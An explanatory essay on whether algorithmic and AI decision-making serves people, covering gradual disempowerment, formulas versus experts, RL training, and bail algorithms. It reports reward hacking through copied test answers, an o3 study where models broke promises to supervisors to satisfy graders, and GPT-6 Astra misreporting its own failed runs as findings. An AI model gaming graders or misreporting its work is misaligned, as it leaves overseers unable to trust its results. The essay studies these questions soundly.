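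Contract theory, the branch of economics that includes Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, offers a more precise reason to care about ownership. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize that Holmstrom shared with Oliver Hart, summarises a 1997 article by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. They considered services such as prisons, whose quality a government cannot fully specify in a contract. A public manager has little incentive to improve quality or cut costs, because the government cannot credibly promise a reward for either. A private contractor has more incentive to do both, but its incentive to cut costs is typically too strong.

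Applied to nH Predict, this suggests that a public insurer would have had less reason to tighten the discharge target and less reason to build a better program. Private ownership is therefore most dangerous where quality is hard to specify and cutting it saves a lot of money. This conclusion is narrower than the AI Now Institute's and easier to defend.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They start by claiming that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they depend on them. People exert visible control by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have some less visible influence, even where they have no vote, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and workers spend much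 of it on things they want.

If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. The authors predict the following sequence:

1. Firms replace workers and hand more decisions to AI, because those that refuse fall behind.
2. Income moves away from workers, so markets respond less to what ordinary people want.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to heed citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.
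4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence law and culture, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. On this argument, the result could be human extinction. All of this could happen while every AI system followed its instructions and economic output, the usual proxy for prosperity, kept rising.

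The paper reports no measured outcomes. It proposes tracking measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but gives no figures for them. It also gives no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out. The same article describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, in which workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and demand for skills showed no consistent trend. These findings are compatible with the first step of the sequence, but also with ordinary automation.

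Evidence about individuals doesn't settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests how individual disempowerment could lead to societal disempowerment. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work reflected human values less well, important work would drift away from those values. But the paper treats societal disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than anything that happens to a person in a conversation.

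The most serious objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers who lose their income can strike or elect a hostile government, and public alarm about AI could provoke major conflict well before the decline is complete. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that it may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

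That reply shows how resistance could fail, but not that it would. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so a state can rely partly on income its citizens did not earn and still answer to them. Jedlička doesn't assign probabilities to his alternative either. He makes a good case that there are more possible futures than Kulveit and colleagues describe, including violent ones.

### Every organisation uses proxies

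A defender of firms can reply that nobody manages anything large without proxies. Schools use examination results and governments use national income. Public bodies, which have no shareholders, also game their measures. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the social research foundation ISRF, describes how English hospitals responded to a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours of admission. They brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the weeks when officials measured performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff could meet the target, and others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

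Doing without targets also has drawbacks. The English health service had chronically long waits for 40 years before the government introduced its system of targets, and a hospital that measures nothing can neglect patients without anyone noticing. So critics cannot object merely that a firm uses a proxy. They need to show that AI or corporate control makes proxies more harmful than they already were.

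Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests one way AI could lead organisations to neglect work they don't measure. In the model, a fixed wage works because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it sensibly among tasks if asked. A salaried nurse still notices when a patient is in pain, but a scoring program gives pain no weight unless somebody includes it in the data and the objective. An organisation that replaces nurses with such a program loses attention that it was getting free and may never have known about. The argument applies less clearly to chatbots, since they can raise concerns that nobody listed.

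An advantage of software is that a firm can change the objective for every case overnight, whereas hospital managers may take years to change their habits. Whether a firm uses that power to correct a harmful proxy depends on its incentives. The fairest test of AI's own contribution would compare organisations that set the same target, some leaving the work to people and others to software, to see which did more damage to the things nobody was measuring.

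## The defence of calculation, markets and institutions

People with different interests have made three independent arguments for leaving more decisions to software. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that simple formulas predict better than experts. A group of economists argues that human judgement becomes more valuable as the price of prediction falls. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect firms and governments to adopt AI slowly and to control it much as they do other technology.

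### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert draws a conclusion from the facts. In the statistical or *actuarial* method, a formula fixed beforehand turns them into a prediction, such as the chance that a prisoner will offend again after release. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two, and the formula did at least as well in every one. Later research mostly agrees. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

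Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained in a 1989 article in *Science* why a crude formula might beat an expert. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas an expert's answer can change with tiredness or with the case she has just seen. Statistical methods also weight each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome, while people give too much weight to facts that are merely striking. Clinicians also seldom find out what happened to their patients, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

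In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes defended the use of formulas even when nobody has optimised their weights. A university could, for example, put applicants' grades and test scores on a common scale and add them up. Dawes thought that experts know which facts matter and whether each one should raise or lower the score, but are bad at combining them. His formulas therefore still rely on the judgement of someone who knows the field to choose the facts.

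Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. If a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would overrule the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this, but replied that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions, and worsen more predictions than they improve. The three would allow exceptions only rarely.

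The difficulty is deciding how rarely to override a program. Meehl's argument supports distrust of casual overrides, but not a quota on them. A case manager who must keep patients' stays within 1% of a program's projections can make hardly any exceptions, even for a patient who plainly cannot look after herself.

### Bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended the argument in *Noise* (2021). They distinguish bias, the average error in a set of judgements, from noise, the scatter among judgements that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If one set a premium of $9,500, another might set $16,700, so what a customer paid depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case.

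The usual measure of overall error, *mean squared error*, is the average of the squared errors, and it equals bias² + noise². Suppose a patient needs 20 days in a nursing home, and four case managers estimate 14, 18, 22 and 26. Their average is 20, so they have no bias, but their squared errors are 36, 4, 4 and 36, which average 20. A formula that always gives 17 is three days too low every time, but it has no noise, so its mean squared error is 9. By this measure the formula is more than twice as accurate as the case managers.

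A patient might still prefer the case managers. They cut care short by six days in one case and two days in another, an average of two days across the four cases, whereas the formula cuts it short by three days every time. Mean squared error weights a day too many in a nursing home the same as a day too few. Choosing that measure is a judgement about what matters, and an insurer and a patient could reasonably disagree about it.

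But the formula's error is much easier to repair. Anyone who can run it on past cases can find the missing three days and add them, which improves every later estimate. An auditor can also change one fact, such as the patient's age, and see whether the answer changes. This is hard to do with a person, who may remember the first version of the case, and whose stated reasons may not be her actual ones.

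The Epic sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases, illustrates both the strength and the weakness of this point. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the model's training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model did well on old records partly because they showed that a doctor had spotted the infection, and it did badly on patients who had not yet been diagnosed. An engineer can delete a variable like that, which is not possible with a doctor's intuition. But the developers missed the mistake in testing, and hospitals used the flawed model.

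Such repairs should often be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most applied decades-old statistical methods to a fairly small set of facts. Those formulas are simple enough to inspect if their owners permit it.

The defence therefore holds only if the recorded outcome is the one people want, new cases resemble old ones, and somebody who can change the formula wants to correct it. A nursing-home stay cut short by lack of money, for example, is not an outcome people want. Until somebody corrects a biased formula, it applies to every patient, and none can escape it by being assigned a more generous case manager. Critics can also make a narrower objection, because *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a page of notes on this research, mentions areas where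 clinicians seem to do as well as the statistics.

### When prediction gets cheaper

Two goods are *complements* if a fall in the price of one makes the other more valuable, as cheaper petrol does for cars, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue that recent AI is best understood as a fall in the price of prediction, which they define as using known information to generate new information. They then ask how cheaper prediction affects the value of judgement.

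The economists define judgement as finding out what each possible result of an action would be worth. A bank will refuse a card payment it knows is fraudulent and approve one it knows is genuine. If it is unsure, it has to work out how bad it would be to refuse a genuine payment and how bad to approve a fraudulent one. This is narrower than judgement as Weizenbaum or Smith understood it. The economists take the list of possible actions as given, and their definition does not include taking responsibility for the decision.

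Their model shows why a forecast can be worthless by itself. A decision-maker can take a safe action with a known result, or a risky one that might turn out better or worse. If she receives a perfect forecast of her situation but has not worked out what the risky action would lead to in it, she will still choose the safe one. If she can also work that out, the forecast saves her effort, because she only has to consider the situation that will arise.

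Medical treatment is a good test of the claim. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients have a disease, and doctors cannot tell which. One drug gains 10 points for each patient who is ill. Among healthy patients, the half who tolerate it well lose 1 point each and the other half lose 5. Treating everyone gains 300 points for the ill and loses 210 for the healthy, a net gain of 90. A doctor who correctly judges which patients would tolerate the drug if healthy, and treats only those, gains 150 points for 15 ill patients and loses 35 for 35 healthy ones. Her net gain is 115, so her judgement adds 25 points. If she has a perfect diagnostic test, she treats only the 30 who are ill, gains 300 points, and no longer has any reason to ask how the drug would affect someone healthy.

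Every healthy person who takes a second drug loses 5 points. Among the ill, half gain 10 points and half lose 2 because they are frail. Without a test, the doctor should treat nobody, and judging who is frail makes no difference. With a perfect test, treating all the ill gains 150 − 30 = 120 points, while treating only the robust gains 150.

| What the doctor judges | Value without a test | Value with a perfect test |
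|---|---|---|
| Which healthy patients would tolerate the first drug | 25 | 0 |
| Which ill patients are too frail for the second drug | 0 | 30 |

So better prediction makes one judgement unnecessary and another valuable. Agrawal and colleagues recognise that AI does not always raise the value of judgement. They prove that, in their model, prediction and judgement are complements where judgement is slow or difficult and substitutes where it is easy. Without a forecast, someone who thinks quickly would often work out both possible situations, so an improvement in her thinking would help her with both. With a forecast she works out only one, so the same improvement helps her less.

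Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, add a second kind of judgement, the ability to notice that something could be improved, which they show always complements the tool. A worker spots an improvement with probability γ, makes it, and looks for another, stopping when she fails to find one. If each improvement is worth M, her work is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average. That is M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4M for one with γ = 0.8, so a tool that raises M from 10 to 15 adds 5 to the value of the first worker's work and 20 to the second's.

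In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) describe a study of call-centre staff in which an AI tool raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and less skilled workers, with little effect on the most experienced. They think the tool helped novices to predict the best reply, which had been the experts' main advantage. They expect AI to widen the gap between experts and novices where the difference lies in judgement instead.

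Critics have two good replies. The first is that the model includes only one decision-maker's values, which in the card example are the bank's. If the bank wrongly refuses a payment and strands a traveller abroad, her hardship counts only to the extent that the bank expects to lose her business. Less expensive prediction could make the bank's judgement more valuable without leading the bank to treat her any better. The economists' conclusion would reassure the public only if the people who judge the outcomes also consider everyone affected by them.

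The second reply is that the economists' model assumes only people can judge. In 2019 the economists saw no way for a machine to work out what people value, beyond simple experiments in closed settings. Chatbot developers now train AI models to predict which answers people will prefer. If such a system could reliably predict how a frail patient would weigh pain against going home, judgement as the economists define it would become another prediction. The scarce resource might then be a person who answers for the decision, which their definition leaves out.

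### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to change the economy greatly, but over decades and with people in control. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and other organisations have to change how they work before the products do much good. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but using it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate most of the software agents that businesses now use.

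Slow adoption gives organisations time to catch mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The argument is persuasive for failures that the owner notices and dislikes, but an insurer whose program ends care too early may notice only that its costs have fallen. Slow adoption of new methods also does not protect people from the old statistical formulas that already help to decide who gets insurance or bail.

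Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of market discipline is the self-driving car industry, where they believe safety contributed to commercial success. Waymo was cautious about deployment and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and did worse, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. However, the example covers only four companies, counting Tesla, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence. A regulator made that decision, so the example supports licensing as much as competition.

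Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because customers and workers could not tell how dangerous the companies were. This stopped when inspections, liability and labelling made the companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the usual safeguard of having a person approve every machine decision. They expect it either to become a formality or to lose out to cheaper, less safe alternatives. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

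They admit one exception, social media. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies towards feeds with more recommendations, and regulators were slow to respond. After a car crash, people can usually identify the car, whereas a teenager's unhappiness has many possible causes and researchers still dispute how much feeds contribute. The institutional defence thus depends on whether injured people can tell what injured them and who was responsible. A wrongly refused insurance claim falls in between, since the patient knows that payment has stopped but may never learn that a program was involved.

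The defence relies on ordinary institutions to restrain firms, so it also needs governments that work. Thompson, a journalist, argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI may not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that keeping dangerous models out of circulation would gain only months and would expand state power for the long term. But they conceded, awkwardly for this defence, that the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support.

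None of this is a case for leaving companies alone. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms AI does now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. They also think that, if AI is a normal technology, inequality, worse working conditions and concentrated power matter more than the catastrophes other researchers fear, because these harms come from organisations using AI in their own interests.

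### What customers gain

When critics add up what firms take, they often leave out the benefits to customers. If a nursing home costs $400 a day and a program correctly identifies ten days that a patient does not need, cutting those days frees $4,000 for lower premiums or other people's care. The patient also gets home sooner, which most patients want. A chatbot can explain a tenancy agreement at any hour to someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

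Economists measure such gains as *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. This is hard to measure for free products, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people money to give them up. In their 2019 study, the typical Facebook user wanted roughly $40 to $50 to go without it for a month. Across many millions of users, that is a very large benefit to weigh against any harm. However, users may have wanted this much partly because they would be the only one among their friends to leave, in which case some might be happier if everybody left together.

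Savings also reach customers only if competition forces firms to pass them on. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists "AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper" from February 2026 and a July 2026 essay on the risk that business customers become locked in to their AI suppliers. Even where switching is easy, customers can compare premiums much more easily than they can compare how insurers treat claims.

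## Are current AI systems narrow optimisers?

An AI system can be narrow in the range of tasks it can do or in what its developers train it to increase. nH Predict is narrow in both ways. A chatbot can do many kinds of tasks, but its developers may still have trained it to increase a few scores that leave out much of what people want. The critics' first claim is about those scores, so a chatbot's range of tasks does not refute it.

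Scoring systems, pricing systems and ranked feeds are clearly narrow optimisers. Their makers choose an outcome or a formula in advance, and nothing outside it affects the result. A rent-setting program with better data would be more accurate, but it would still be just as narrow.

Chatbots are harder to classify. In the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next word, but the text covers almost everything people write about, so the model has to learn a good deal about medicine, law and manners to predict it well. Critics who see chatbots as narrow optimisers point more to later training, which uses tasks that a computer can check.

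### Training on checkable tasks

This stage uses *reinforcement learning*. A common version works as follows:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, which differ because its choice of words is partly random.
3. A *grader*, usually another program, scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
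5. The cycle starts again with new problems.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a small experiment that used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per round, or 51,200 attempts over 100 rounds.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one round strengthens a habit in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show the habit and Ā is the average *advantage* of those attempts. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

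Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a programming problem pass the test. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

| Habit | Attempts with the habit | Passes among them | Average advantage (Ā) | π × Ā |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking its own work | 4 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Copying the test's expected answers into the program | 2 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
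| Explaining the program clearly | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This round strengthens cheating the most, because the grader records only whether the program passed. Clear explanation is not strengthened because it doesn't affect the score, and it would start to disappear if it led to slightly fewer passes. Developers can add a check for copied answers or ask people to rate the explanations, but only after somebody notices the problem and finds a way to score it.

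Beam's developers found that this kind of training can make a habit much more or less common. Across 318 training runs, they predicted these changes more accurately from a habit's starting frequency and its advantage together than from its starting frequency alone.

The choice of what to reward also matters when the task is simply to get the right answer. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 100 rounds of training on problems with known answers raised a model's accuracy from 43% to 75% on 512 held-out problems. When the researchers instead rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, which needs no answer key, accuracy still rose by 20 percentage points, but the model's answers narrowed to the ones it had already favoured.

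### What people can afford to check

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They expect AI to take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious the task used to be. Finding out whether the result is what people wanted still takes human time and experience. The cost of automating work therefore falls quickly while the cost of verifying it does not. They call the distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the *measurability gap*. It divides work into four zones:

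| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code because users can judge the results in seconds. They see the danger in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work can satisfy every available measure and still miss what people intended. They call the apparent value of such work "counterfeit utility".

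Catalini and colleagues also argue that a firm can have a financial reason not to check its AI's decisions. Suppose an insurer pays $1 for software to assess a claim, and would have to pay a nurse $300 to check the result properly. If 2% of unchecked decisions are wrong and each wrong decision causes $50,000 of losses, checking would prevent an average loss of $1,000 per claim. But the insurer expects to bear only a tenth of that loss, or $100, so it saves money by not hiring the nurse. If the law made the insurer pay the full loss, it would hire her. They recommend liability rules of this kind.

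Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat human judgement as the scarce complement to cheap prediction. Catalini and colleagues disagree, because they expect AI agents to take over much of the judging as well, leaving verification scarce. Their argument is a theoretical model, though, and the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens in it largely because they assume that people cannot get much faster at checking. They distrust AI as a checker of other AI, since both may have the same blind spots. But a proof checker is ordinary software, and it can check a long formal proof with almost no human effort. The gap may well close in mathematics and parts of programming while it widens in decisions about care, where nobody can write down a complete test.

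### General models at real work

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as a single model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, and build and test a website, which is a wide range of tasks. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI" (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), meaning artificial general intelligence that is much better at some things than at others.

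The Remote Labor Index tests how far this range extends to paid work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system at the index's release matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, a rapid improvement that still left it short on most projects.

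In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own jobs at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. They graded work in five categories against the standards they apply to employees. The two leading models met 65% of those standards on average, and generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

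The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. If models with similar test scores can differ this much at real work, the tests must leave out much of what an employer wants.

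"None on any task" sounds worse than it is. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, which tilted the study towards tasks that models hadn't mastered. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. And weakness at open-ended work doesn't prove that training on checkable tasks caused it, because people find such work hard too.

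### Do models learn to pursue the score?

A model that behaves well in training may have learned to do what its developers want, or it may have learned to work out what the grader will score highly and do it, which is called *reward-seeking*. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) warns against confusing reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means scoring well through actions the designers did not intend. A program that steers a game's boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a grader. A chatbot that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

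Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run that included no safety training. They then wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership valued honesty, and another on documents with those preferences swapped. Finally, they gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

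| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behaviour changed because of the suggestion that the grader wanted honesty when the leadership supposedly did not.

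The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

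This is the best evidence that training on checkable tasks can make a general model pursue the score itself. But Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding tasks they tested, and these copies of o3 were never sold to the public. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of the training.

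Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for predicting which traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Suppose developers spend 1,000 rounds on 100 kinds of task, ten rounds on each. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced in ten rounds, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety made reward-seeking prevail even when it was rare at the start.

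Doing what the user asked also works on every kind of task, so by the same reasoning training should favour honest effort. Reward-seeking earns more only where graders reward something the developers did not intend, as when a test passes a program with copied answers. The more common these grading mistakes are, the more plausible the critics' prediction becomes.

### Training on stated values

Developers also train models on values that simple tests can't measure. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* recounts how Anthropic added training in traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with its Claude 3 models in 2024. Anthropic has since written a constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises it around five values, including honesty and care, on the grounds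 that capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Whether this makes models less narrow depends on how far the training carries over to situations it did not include. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits. Learning to advise people seems to have taught the models something more general than the right answers to particular cases.

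OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice, and it became harder to steer towards harm. Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce this with open models and their own data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with two other models. They attributed the weaker results to the quality of their data and to the newer models having less room to improve.

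AI systems can do some of this work too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults in tests the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents had scores to work towards.

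Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Reward-seeking makes the good results harder to interpret. If reinforcement learning rewards honesty, a model may become honest, or it may only learn that graders reward honesty. The late copy of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and would have looked trustworthy to anyone who ran only that test. OpenAI's improvements extended to kinds of grading that it had not used in training. This counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a capable model might guess what an unfamiliar grader rewards.

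### Where the word "narrow" fits

Scoring systems, pricing systems and ranked feeds are narrow optimisers. Current chatbots have broad abilities, and the way developers train them is only partly narrow. But a firm can still use a broad model for a narrow purpose. If an insurer told a chatbot to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of a forecast, the chatbot might point out that a patient lives alone, but the insurer could still judge the chatbot by the length of her stay.

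Most of the critics' wider argument does not depend on current AI systems being narrow optimisers. People may defer more readily to a model that can discuss anything than to a program that produces one number. A firm could also use a model with excellent general judgement to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The premise matters most to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, which depends on the objective leaving something out entirely. Critics who rely on that result need to show what a particular system's objective omits, which is easy for a rent-setting program and much harder for a chatbot.

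| Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring systems, pricing systems and feeds pursue narrow objectives | Moderate | Consistent observation of how their makers build them |
| General models still fall short of professionals on most open-ended work | Moderate | Epoch's study and the Remote Labor Index agree |
| Training on checkable tasks increases reward-seeking | Weak | Laboratory tests on unreleased copies of one model, and no effect in another |
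| Training on values carries over to new situations | Weak | Laboratory tests, with uneven results across models |
| The measurability gap is widening | Argument only | A theoretical model |

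## Do algorithms decide better than the people they replace?

A system built to increase one number might still decide better than the person it replaces. The longest record of comparisons comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and fixed rules predicted the same thing, such as a diagnosis or a student's grades. The rules did clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with little difference in the other 65. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. If clinicians were right about 60 patients in 100, a rule with that advantage would be right about 66.

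The gap is smaller than Meehl's admirers sometimes imply, but even a tie favours the rule, because it costs almost nothing to run. Long experience did not help the experts catch up. They also did worse relative to the rule when the evidence included an interview, although interviews might have been expected to give them a great advantage.

Most of these studies checked predictions against outcomes that were already recorded, but in many real cases the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees.

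### Bail and the missing outcomes

An American judge who rules on bail decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These rulings are an unusually fair way to compare judges with algorithms, because the law tells judges to consider little except the risk that the defendant will miss court or, in most places, commit another crime. But researchers learn what a defendant does only if the judge releases him. If an algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back for trial. His records may make him look harmless even if he threatened a witness in the courthouse.

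Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) partly got around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records from New York City. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case there, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm then picks which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 it would also have jailed, based on its risk ratings. The lenient judge released the other 80, so their outcomes are on record. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

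The algorithm did choose better. In a fuller simulation, which also had to estimate whether people jailed by judges would have missed court if released, it cut missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to about 42% fewer people with no rise in missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues thought a key problem was that judges treat noise as signal. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the arrests dated from 2008 to 2013 and the algorithm never advised a judge.

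Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation but often overrode the recommendation. To estimate what the algorithm would have achieved alone, they compared judges of different leniency. Suppose the algorithm would release everyone with a score up to some cutoff. One judge releases 80% of those people, and 15% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. A second judge releases 90%, and the figure is 16%. Extending the line to 100% suggests a rate of 17% for the algorithm. The researchers then compared the algorithm with judges who released the same overall share of defendants, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient.

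The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance.

These estimates depend on how one extends the line, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other methods. The results also held when they counted only missed court dates, or only new violent offences. Judges caring about violence and forgiving missed court dates therefore can't explain the results.

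### Diagnosis and job interviews

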